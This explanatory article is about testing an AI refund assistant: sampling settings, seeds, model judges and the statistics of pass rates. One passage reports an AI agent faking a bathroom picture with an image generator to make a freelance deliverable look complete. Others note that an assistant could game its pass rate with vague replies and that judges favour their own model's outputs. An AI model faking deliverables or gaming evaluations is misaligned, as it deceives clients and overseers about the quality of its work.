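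OpenAI has also deprecated the system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration behind a reply. OpenAI had told developers that outputs would "mostly" be identical if the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched. The fingerprint could change a few times a year when OpenAI updated its servers. Without it, a tester who gets a different reply from the same seed has one less way to tell whether the server configuration has changed.

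Control over temperature and top-p is disappearing from many newer models too:

| Models | Setting temperature or top-p |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Any value other than the default causes an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can cause an error |
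| Gemini 3.6 Flash | The API ignores the value |
| Gemini 4 Neon, Hydrogen, Carbon and Argon | Google tells developers to remove both settings |

The OpenAI entries follow from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove these settings whenever the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first, so they never accept these settings. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI warns only in general terms that newer reasoning models may not support every setting.

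Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list the restrictions on the Claude models. The November 2026 entry for Claude Fable 5.2 does not mention temperature or top-p, so a team that wants to set them should first check whether the API accepts them. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still allows testers to change these settings, but doing so may also remove the watermark that Anthropic adds to generated text.

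Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps only the k most probable tokens) on 21 July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores custom values and uses its defaults, which are a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. Google plans to make future generations return an error instead. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* and a separate Google Cloud guide covering Gemini 4 both advise deleting the settings from all requests.

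An ignored setting is worse for a tester than an error. If the harness sends temperature 0 to Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model uses 1.0, but the trial record lists 0. This mismatch can begin partway through a project. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a test suite that used the older model at temperature 0 probably switched to a different model and default sampling that day, without any error message.

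The harness can check whether the temperature setting works by sending the same prompt twenty times at temperature 0, for example a request to describe a lamp in one sentence. Most of the replies should at least begin the same way. If they differ within the first few words, the setting is probably having no effect. The prompt should have many good answers, because a question with one obvious answer will produce similar replies at any temperature.

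Google suggests writing explicit rules into the system instruction to make output more deterministic. This can make behaviour much more consistent. If the prompt tells the assistant exactly when to escalate, the score for "escalate" may rise from 2 to 6 in those cases, which would raise its probability at a temperature of 1 from 66.5% to 99.1%. But the software still draws each token at random, so the wording will continue to vary and the assistant could still occasionally make a wrong decision.

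### Why temperature 0 tests a different system

Decoding settings are part of the system under test, so a test that changes them tests a different system. With the refund scores, a tester could run the same request a million times at temperature 0 and never see an approval, but at 0.7, the setting customers get, 4.4% of replies would approve the refund.

Testing at temperature 0 can also overstate how often the assistant fails. If "approve" had the highest score and approval was wrong, the assistant would fail every time at temperature 0, but would sometimes make the right decision at a higher temperature. For a single decision like this one, greedy decoding gives a failure rate of either 0% or 100%.

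Testing at temperature 0 can badly distort a pass rate. Suppose the assistant has a 90% chance of giving a correct explanation on every request, so it fails clause D, which requires 95%. If greedy decoding produces the correct explanation each time, a test at temperature 0 will give a pass rate of 100%.

Greedy decoding does not necessarily produce the model's most probable reply either, because it picks the most probable token one step at a time. For example, a reply might open with "Unfortunately" (60%) or "Thanks" (40%). If the most probable continuation after "Unfortunately" has a 50% chance, the whole reply has a probability of 30%. If one continuation after "Thanks" has a 90% chance, that reply has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding starts with "Unfortunately" and so misses the reply that customers would see most often.

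Low temperatures can also cause failures. Google Cloud notes in its advice on sampling settings that a model may keep generating text without stopping, and that raising the temperature to at least 0.1 may help. It also suggests a higher temperature when replies are too short or too generic. Google gives no failure rates, but its advice suggests that an assistant could get stuck in a test at temperature 0 and work normally for customers at a higher temperature.

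Ahmed and colleagues audited sixteen models under greedy decoding, so their compliance rates describe the models at that setting. The same models might comply more or less often in products that use a higher temperature.

Repeating the test at temperature 0 is a poor way to estimate how likely each reply is at 0.7, because any variation between replies comes from rounding and server load. If the shop runs its own server and the harness sends one request at a time, the test may also miss the batch sizes in which customers' requests will be processed.

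The shop should therefore test at the settings it plans to use, including the reasoning effort, and repeat each request. If it wants to know whether a lower temperature would improve the assistant, it can run the same sample of requests at both temperatures and compare the pass rates. It then has to use the better setting in the live system as well.

When a model's sampling settings are fixed, testers can't make the mistake of testing with different settings from the ones customers get, but they also lose a convenient way to make failures easier to repeat.

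### Good uses of a fixed seed

A fixed seed is mainly useful for replaying a failure. Suppose trial 17 produces a strange approval. If the shop runs its own model on a deterministic server, the same seed will reproduce the approval. With a commercial API it may not, so the saved trace is a safer record.

The seed is much less useful for checking whether a fix worked. Changing the prompt changes the scores, so the same random numbers now select from different probabilities. Suppose the assistant wrongly approves this request in 4.4% of replies, and the developer adds a sentence to the prompt that doesn't change that rate. The wrong approval will disappear about 96% of the time when the developer reruns trial 17. To test the fix, the developer needs many runs with new random numbers.

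A repeatable reply can also help test the ordinary code around the model. Canned replies are a cheaper way to do this, but they do not test the connection to a real model.

Fixed seeds can also make comparisons between two versions more precise. With the refund scores and a temperature of 1, two independent runs of the same assistant make different decisions about 49% of the time by chance. If both runs use the same random numbers and the same scores, their decisions never differ. A small change in the scores would then cause only a few differences, which the tester could attribute to that change.

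This advantage fades as replies get longer. Once the two versions produce different tokens, each continues a different text, and the shared random numbers no longer keep them aligned. Sharing random numbers is therefore most useful for short outputs, such as a one-word decision. Giving both versions the same requests also reduces the noise, and does not require a seed for the model.

Seeds are entirely reliable in most of the test harness's ordinary code. A seed can fix which 500 requests the tester draws from last month's conversations, the order of the trials and the prices in randomly generated test cases. Another team with the same seed, data and software can then recreate the same test set, even if the model answers it differently.

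### One seed is one sample

On a deterministic server, 20 trials of one request with the same seed all produce the same reply, so a result of "20 out of 20" counts as a single observation. Giving each trial its own recorded seed lets the tester sample different replies and still replay any of them.

Using one seed for many different requests can distort the pass rate. The refund assistant replies in JSON, so its decision may always come at the same position in the reply. If the software derives each random number from only the seed and the position, every decision will use the same number. Suppose the model gives all 1,000 requests in a test the 9% chance of approval from the earlier example. At a temperature of 1, the test should produce about 90 approvals. With a single seed, it will produce either none or 1,000, depending on whether that one number falls above 0.91. Real requests have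 different probabilities, so the effect would be less extreme, but the pass rate would still depend too much on one draw.

Reporting the best result from several seeds is misleading for the same reason as rerunning failed trials. Suppose the assistant explains its decisions correctly 90% of the time, and the tester requires at least 95 successes in 100 trials. The assistant will pass by luck about 6% of the time. If the tester repeats the test with ten different seeds, the chance of at least one pass is about 45%.

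The same thing can happen gradually. A team that always tests with seed 5 will tend to keep prompt changes that happen to work with seed 5. The team can keep that seed for debugging, but it should use new seeds for the test that decides whether to release the assistant. The number of seeds it needs depends on how precisely it has to know the pass rate.

### Seeds in image models

Many image generators use diffusion, in which the software starts with random noise and a model removes it over a series of steps, guided by the prompt. The seed fixes the starting noise, so the same seed usually produces the same or nearly the same picture if the model, prompt, settings and software are also the same. Changing the image size or the number of steps can change the picture even when the seed stays the same. Some methods also add new noise at every step, and the seed has to control that noise too for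 the result to be repeatable. A service may also have a language model rewrite the prompt first, and the rewrite can vary between identical requests. Rounding differences often change only small details, because the process adjusts pixel values gradually instead of choosing discrete words. If the shop used such a model to illustrate its products, one good picture of a lamp from seed 5 would be little evidence of what the next hundred seeds would produce, and some of those pictures might show the lamp with two switches.

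## Judging whether an output satisfies a clause

The simplest grader compares the output with a stored answer, but this rarely works for free text. "We've approved your refund because the lamp arrived broken" and "Your lamp was damaged on arrival, so you'll get your 60 euros back" are both good explanations, but they share few words. Scoring similarity doesn't solve the problem. "You can return items within 30 days of delivery" and "You can return items within 30 days of ordering" are almost identical, but only one states the shop's policy correctly. Exact comparison is still useful for the decision field when the contract allows only one decision.

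### Choosing a grader for each clause

The graders that testers can trust most are usually the ones that can check least. This table starts with the most trustworthy:

| Grader | What it can check | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code that reads the output | Format, amounts, fixed phrases | It misses wording that nobody anticipated |
| Code that reads the final state of the environment | What the system did | It misses effects outside the data it reads |
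| Comparison between outputs (metamorphic testing) | Whether an irrelevant change affects behaviour | It passes a system that makes the same mistake every time |
| A model acting as judge | Meaning | It makes errors that depend on style, wording and who wrote the output |
| Human experts | Meaning, including unusual cases | They are slow and expensive, and they disagree |

For clause A, code can parse the reply and check the decision field. For clause B, code should add up the approved refunds in the test database after the trial. For clause C, code must check both that the decision is "escalate" and that the database contains no new approval. The assistant must also name the missing record in its reply to the customer, which it could do in many ways. If it also has to put the record's name in a separate JSON field, code can check that field.

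Clause D needs a model judge, along with human experts to measure how often the judge is wrong. Code can still check any dates and amounts in the explanation. Under Song's method, a run passes only if it satisfies both the code checks and the model's rubric, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for a wrong amount.

### Two metamorphic relations

Rewording a request or changing the customer's name should not change the distribution of the assistant's decisions, just as a rude customer should get the same treatment as a polite one.

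Suppose a customer asks for a 60-euro refund for a broken lamp. The policy permits either approval or escalation, and the assistant approves 60% of the time and escalates the rest. Two runs of the same request will produce different decisions 48% of the time. If a tester runs the request once with the name Anna and once with the name Mehmet and gets different decisions, that is almost no evidence that the name had an effect.

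The tester therefore needs many trials with each name. With 200 trials per name, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 5 percentage points between the approval rates. Approval rates of 60% and 52% would be weak evidence of a difference, while 60% and 35% would be hard to explain by chance. The tester should also compare the other decisions, because an assistant could approve 60% of requests under both names but refuse 5% under one and 30% under the other.

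The name has to change in both the order record and the message. Otherwise the assistant may reasonably escalate because the names don't match. Rewording the message is riskier because it can change the facts. For example, "I think it was broken when it arrived" is a weaker claim than "It arrived broken". A person should therefore check the rewordings before the test.

Overall averages can also hide the effect of rewording. If rewording raises the approval rate from 40% to 60% on half the requests and lowers it from 60% to 40% on the other half, the overall rate stays at 50%. To detect these changes, the tester has to compare the two versions of each request.

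The shop could add a fifth clause on equal treatment, stating that changing the name must not change the probability of any decision by more than 5 percentage points. The clause needs a tolerance because no finite number of trials can show that two distributions are exactly equal.

### Rubrics for model judges

A model judge usually works from a written rubric. To grade clause D, it also needs the policy, the order record and the reply. The rubric could ask:

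1. Does the explanation rely on a rule in the current policy?
2. Do its dates and amounts match the order record?
3. Does the rule lead to the decision?
4. Is everything it promises allowed by the policy?

An explanation should pass only if it satisfies all four rubric items. If every explanation satisfies three of the four, the average rubric score is 75% but the pass rate is zero. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a similar gap on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The best models met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

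Small changes to a rubric can affect close cases. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model use a rubric to rank all eight answers to each question. For 100 of the questions, the models also ranked the answers without the rubric. The two rankings agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time, but had the same full order only 16.1% of the time. The rubric mostly reordered answers of similar quality. A rubric can also be too literal, as when the judges in Ahmed and colleagues' audit marked down instructions for CPR.

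Some of those reorderings may be ordinary variation, because a judge is a generative model too and can grade the same output differently each time. If a judge passes a borderline explanation 70% of the time, two gradings of it will agree only 58% of the time. Taking the majority of three gradings raises the chance of a pass to 78%, so the grade is more stable but also wrong more often if the explanation should fail. The tester can measure this variation separately from the assistant's by saving 100 replies and having the judge grade each one several times. The repeated grades don't count as extra trials of the assistant, because it produced each reply only once.

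Judges may also reward length. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after they accounted for which model wrote it. This isn't necessarily an error, because longer answers may contain more useful information. The shop can test its judge with another metamorphic relation, by adding a polite but empty sentence to each explanation and checking whether the pass rate changes.

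### Preference for a model's own output

Several studies have found that judges favour output from their own model. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve to rank first. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave the same answer. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

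The judges didn't know which model had written each answer. When the researchers revealed the names on 200 questions, the average effect fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. Physicians are still reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't yet show which judges come closest to expert opinion.

A conformance test needs a pass-or-fail verdict, and a judge's bias in ranking answers may not carry over to such verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5.

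Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges favour their own outputs when grading each criterion yes or no. Among outputs that failed a criterion, they measured how much more often a judge wrongly passed its own than those of unrelated models. On formatting instructions simple enough for code to check, such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges favoured themselves on average, but the effect was statistically significant for only two.

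When judging outputs on a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed outputs as those of unrelated models. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so this ratio may reflect few errors. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, judges' preference for their own outputs shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. However, some judges there, including Llama 4 Maverick, were less lenient with their own outputs than with others'.

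Part of a judge's measured preference for its own answers may come from difficulty grading the questions it answered badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by comparing judges with models of similar ability. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, measured self-preference fell by an average of 98.76%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of eleven models still showed a clear self-preference.

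Whatever causes self-preference, the shop should choose a judge from a different model family than the assistant's. If the assistant counts the 30-day return period from the wrong date, a judge built on the same model may well make the same mistake and pass the explanation. The shop could also take a majority vote of several judges, which reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests but didn't eliminate it.

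### Agreement with human experts

Testers usually validate a judge by having people grade some of the same outputs. The percentage of matching grades can be misleading when most outputs are good. If people grade 96% of the outputs as correct, a judge that passes everything will agree with them 96% of the time without detecting any errors.

Agreement between people has the same problem. Suppose two staff members grade the same 100 explanations and each fails five, with only two failures in common. They agree on 94 explanations, but chance alone would give about 90.5% agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.37. More importantly for the shop, they don't agree on what makes an explanation wrong.

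The shop should have at least two people grade the calibration sample independently, without seeing the judge's grades. They can then discuss any disagreements and, where necessary, clarify the policy or the clause. With only one grader, the tester would be measuring how well the judge matches that person's interpretation.

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Its automated grader agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agree with one another, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

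### Correcting the pass rate

Two numbers describe a yes-or-no judge more usefully than overall agreement. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it fails. The observed pass rate includes correct outputs that pass and wrong outputs that slip through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

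Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Suppose a judge passes 92% of the refund assistant's explanations, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected rate is

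(0.92 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.72 / 0.75 = 96%

The assistant appears to fail clause D before the correction and to satisfy it afterwards. The judge errs less often on correct explanations than on wrong ones, but its errors on correct explanations matter more because there are many more of them to judge. It would pass only about 95% of a perfect assistant's explanations.

The correction can also lower the rate. With the same judge, an assistant that is right half the time would have an observed rate of 57.5%. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 80% and too low when it is above.

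### Uncertainty in the judge's error rates

The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, and small errors in those estimates can change the verdict. If the true sensitivity were 0.97 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 93.5% and the assistant would fail clause D.

Suppose the 92% comes from 1,000 explanations. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 94% to 98%. If the tester instead estimated the error rates from 100 correct and 100 wrong explanations, Lee and colleagues' formula, which includes this extra uncertainty, would give an interval from about 91% to 100%. Having the judge grade another 10,000 explanations would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of sensitivity.

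Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot sample, then dividing the remaining labels according to where the judge's errors add most uncertainty. Their rule would allocate about 170 of the 200 labels to correct explanations and 30 to wrong ones, reducing the margin of error from about 6.5 to 5 points. But if only 4% of explanations are wrong, staff would have to read about 750 randomly chosen ones to find 30. They could write some wrong explanations themselves, but those may be easier for the judge to detect than the assistant's real mistakes.

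The shop may not need the judge at all. If staff graded 200 randomly chosen explanations and ignored the judge, the margin of error at a true rate of 96% would be only about 2.7 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply, and none was accurate enough to beat using the same number of human labels directly on the test. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction has the best chance of helping when the judge is very accurate and the true rate is near 50%, but a refund assistant that meets clause D has a rate far from 50%.

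Prediction-powered inference estimates the human pass rate by taking the judge's pass rate on a large set of outputs and adding the average difference between human and judge grades on a smaller set. Suppose the judge passes 92% of 1,000 explanations. On another 200, staff pass 96% and the judge passes 91%. The estimated staff pass rate is 92 + (96 − 91) = 97%.

A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much influence the judge has:

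estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small set)

The tester chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the judge in this example, the best value is about one third, which gives 96 + ⅓ × (92 − 91) = 96.3%. The margin of error falls from 2.7 points with human grades alone to about 2.4. The gain is modest, but the 1,000 extra grades are inexpensive. If the judge is no better than chance, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades.

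### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the human-labelled calibration sample and in the main test. If this holds, the correction works even when the share of correct outputs differs between the two. Lee and colleagues show that standard prediction-powered inference can become biased when the shares differ. For example, if the calibration sample contains far more disputes than the main test, its average difference between human and judge grades may not apply to the main test.

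A new model can change the judge's error rates. Suppose the shop switches to a model that writes more fluently, and the judge's sensitivity rises from 0.95 to 0.98 while its specificity stays at 0.80. If the new assistant's true pass rate is 92%, the judge will pass about 91.8% of its explanations. Correcting that figure with the old sensitivity gives an estimated true pass rate of 95.7%, so an assistant that violates clause D appears to satisfy it.

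*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for judge error can reverse a comparison when the same error rates are used for both models. Fiedler used two judges to compare Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the correction put it 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 with the other. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant.

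Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. One judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J greatly magnifies any error in the other numbers.

Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident mistake, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++, which also used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 and 13.7 points, about three times too large.

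The problem can occur even when the models' J values don't clearly differ. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, worse than the uncorrected gaps of 4.6 and 3.8 points. PPI++ came within about 1.2 points of the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

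Judges can also become outdated as models improve. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects well enough for a client to accept. The center tuned the judge to match human grades on four earlier models, then tested it on two newer ones. Human graders accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.33% of Claude Opus 4.8's, but the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8%.

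The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it was useful for tracking relative progress. It fell short partly because grading a project properly means opening the files in professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who inspected the 3D model would notice. A judge for clause D could make a similar mistake if it sees the explanation but not the order record.

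The shop should collect new human labels when it adopts a new model. If staff can grade only 200 explanations, they should choose them at random from the new assistant's replies. They can then use those labels to estimate the pass rate directly, to apply PPI++ and to check whether the judge's sensitivity has changed.

### Undecided grades

The judge will be unable to decide on some explanations and, as with timeouts, how the tester counts them can change the verdict. Suppose the judge passes 930 out of 1,000 explanations, fails 30 and marks 40 as undecided. The pass rate is 93% if the tester counts the undecided explanations as failures, 96.9% if the tester drops them and 97% if the tester counts them as passes.

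Staff can often resolve this by grading the 40 undecided explanations themselves. If 24 are correct and the judge's other grades are right, the pass rate is 954/1,000, or 95.4%. In that case, only 60% of the undecided explanations are correct, far below the rate for the rest. Dropping them assumes they would pass as often as the others, which is unlikely because judges tend to leave difficult or badly written replies undecided.

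The right treatment also depends on why the judge couldn't decide. If the order record is missing from the trace, the harness is at fault and the tester should try to recover the record. If the policy doesn't cover the case, the shop has to clarify the policy. But if the assistant writes only "under our policy, we can't refund this", the explanation is too vague to check. Dropping such replies would let an assistant raise its pass rate by giving no reasons in difficult cases. The shop should add to clause D that an explanation must identify the rule it relies on, so that these replies count as failures.

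The Rogan–Gladen correction allows only two grades. A tester who uses it can count "undecided" as a failure in both the main test and the human-labelled sample. Correct explanations that the judge couldn't decide on then lower its measured sensitivity, which the correction accounts for. If the tester instead drops undecided grades from both sets, the corrected rate describes only the explanations that the judge could grade.

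## How many trials a verdict needs

Suppose the shop draws 100 requests at random from the past three months, runs the assistant once on each and finds that 97 explanations agree with the policy, which is above the 95% that clause D requires. An assistant with a true pass rate of 94% would do at least this well about 14% of the time, so the result is fairly weak evidence that the assistant meets the clause.

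### From a count to an interval

Clause D claims that the pass rate p is at least a threshold θ. If every trial uses a fresh random request, the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p. The number of successes in n trials then follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly s successes is

C(n, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s trials out of n. This takes the grades as correct, and a model judge's errors would add more uncertainty.

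A confidence interval turns the count into a range of plausible pass rates. A method for 95% intervals should produce a range that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The best-known formula is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed pass rate s/n, for s passes in n trials, and the square root is the standard error. For 97 passes in 100 trials, it gives 93.7% to 100.3%, which includes impossible rates above 100%. If every trial passes, the interval contains only 100%, even after just 20 trials.

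Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals…*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Two older methods avoid the problem:

- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the rate at which 97 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 97 or fewer would. This gives 91.5% to 99.4%.
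- The Wilson interval contains every rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. This gives 91.5% to 99.0%.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. In a conformance test, though, Clopper–Pearson's error rate never exceeds the stated rate, whereas Wilson's can. With a one-sided 95% bound, clause D passes under Wilson after 52 straight successes. An assistant with a true success rate of exactly 95% produces such a run about 7% of the time, more than the stated 5%.

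### The zero-failure rule

The exact method is especially simple when nothing fails. If the true pass rate were θ, the chance of n straight successes would be θ^n, and a lower pass rate would make it smaller still. To claim a rate of at least θ with 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln θ

For θ = 0.95, that is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, or 59 trials. If the tester is willing to accept a few failures, the same reasoning gives larger numbers:

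| Pass rate to establish | Trials with no failures | With at most one | With at most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Each extra nine multiplies the work by about ten once θ is close to 1.

The tester has to choose a column before starting. Someone who plans 59 trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 93 gives the assistant two chances to pass. An assistant that conforms in exactly 95% of cases then has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

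The smallest test also often rejects good assistants. One with a true pass rate of 98% comfortably satisfies clause D, but it completes 59 trials without a failure only 30% of the time. Running more trials mainly reduces this risk. If the shop runs 234 trials and allows six failures, the same assistant passes 81% of the time, while an assistant with a true pass rate of 95% still passes less than 5% of the time.

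### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Under Bhardwaj's rule, the verdict is "pass" if the whole interval lies at or above θ, "fail" if the whole interval lies below θ, and "inconclusive" if it straddles θ. In his example, θ is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of trials. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 trials and after 100, and becomes a pass at 200, when the lower limit is just above 85%.

For the Wilson interval, a little algebra gives the number of trials at which an observed rate above θ becomes a pass:

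n ≥ 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) / (p̂ − θ)²

At an observed rate of 99%, clause D needs about 115 trials. At 97% it needs about 460, and at 96% about 1,830, because halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the number of trials. An assistant whose true rate is exactly 95% will get an inconclusive verdict about 95% of the time, however many trials the shop runs. The shop therefore needs a rule for what to do when the budget runs out. If the current version is known to be acceptable, keeping it is the cautious choice.

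### Variation between requests and between repeats

The binomial model does not hold when the tester runs the same prompt several times. In a test of 50 prompts, each run 20 times, the assistant might pass all 20 runs on 45 prompts and fail all 20 on the other five. It would then pass 900 of the 1,000 trials. Treating these as 1,000 independent trials gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 points, and a margin of about 2 points either side of 90%.

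That margin is far too small, because the repeats added no information after the first run of each prompt. The right calculation averages the runs of each prompt, which gives 45 scores of 1 and five of 0, and uses the spread of those 50 scores. The standard error is about 4.3 points and the margin about 8. If the contract required 85%, the first calculation would produce a pass and the second an inconclusive verdict. The exact interval for 45 successes out of 50 is 78% to 97%.

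Most assistants fall between this extreme and the simple binomial case. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of the overall pass rate into two parts. Let p_i be the true pass rate on request i. B is the variance of p_i between requests, and W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance between repeats of one request. With n random requests run m times each,

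variance of the measured pass rate = B/n + W/(nm)

More repeats shrink only the second term. In the example, W is zero and B is 0.09, so more repeats would not narrow the margin. If every request had the same 90% pass rate, B would be zero, W would be 0.09 and the naive margin of 2 points would be correct.

Whether B matters depends on the claim. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, a tester who wants the pass rate on only those 50 prompts can make the uncertainty as small as desired by repeating them. But clause D is a claim about the shop's customers, so the choice of prompts still adds uncertainty even if the tester knows every p_i perfectly.

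### Dividing a budget

If the shop can run T trials in total, then n = T/m, and the variance becomes (mB + W)/T. Only the mB term depends on m, so the variance is smallest when m is 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) gives this derivation for a different statistic with the same structure. Running a thousand different requests once each would have justified the 2-point margin.

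The derivation assumes that new requests cost nothing. If preparing a request costs c and each trial costs t, the best number of repeats is

m = √((W/B) × (c/t))

rounded to a whole number. Say staff spend 4 euros' worth of time preparing each case and a trial costs 25 cents, so c/t is 16. If W is four times B, the shop should run each case eight times. If B is four times W, it should run each case twice.

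The benefit of repeating questions shrinks quickly. In Miller's example, the questions' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes W twice B. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, four times by half, and six times by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

Results on real benchmarks also support using more questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU. Its method therefore uses the budget for new questions first and varies the prompt's wording only when the questions run out, which roughly halved the error.

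When the set of requests is fixed, the tester can still choose which ones to repeat most. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends a small pilot, followed by extra repeats in proportion to each question's standard deviation. A request that passes half the time would get about five times as many extra repeats as one that passes 99% of the time. If the pilot is too small, however, it can miss occasional failures. A request that fails one time in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three runs of a three-run pilot, and its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so it would get no extra repeats.

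### Requests that share a source

Different requests can also behave like repeats. If the shop generates 100 test messages by filling ten templates with different prices and dates, an assistant that misreads one template may fail all ten of its messages. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is now the number of messages per template and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between templates. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent trials they are worth.

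Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how much scores vary when grade-school maths problems share templates. The score on a 100-problem test had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the test used ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

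The effect was weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Sharing a source can therefore matter a lot or very little, even when the sources look alike to a tester, so the shop has to measure ρ. It should use earlier results that cover many templates, because a test built from two templates contains almost no information about how templates differ. Qiu found that resampling whole sources within such tests gave intervals that were much too narrow. Miller found that accounting for shared sources tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark.

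### How much agents vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent configuration ten times on the same 500 tasks. For one combination of model and agent software, the standard deviation between runs was higher at temperature 0 (1.2 points) than at the usual setting (0.7). In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "search" and the other with "check". The two runs looked in different places, and only the second fixed the bug.

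Their figures also allow a rough estimate of B and W. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 34.4% of tasks on average with one of the two agent programs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The tasks never changed, so that deviation comes from W alone, which must be about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. The total variance of a single trial is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23, so about half of it lay between repeats of the same task. For Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% with the other program, the same calculation gives about a quarter. Ten runs are too few to estimate these shares precisely, but they show that run-to-run variation alone would understate the uncertainty about new tasks.

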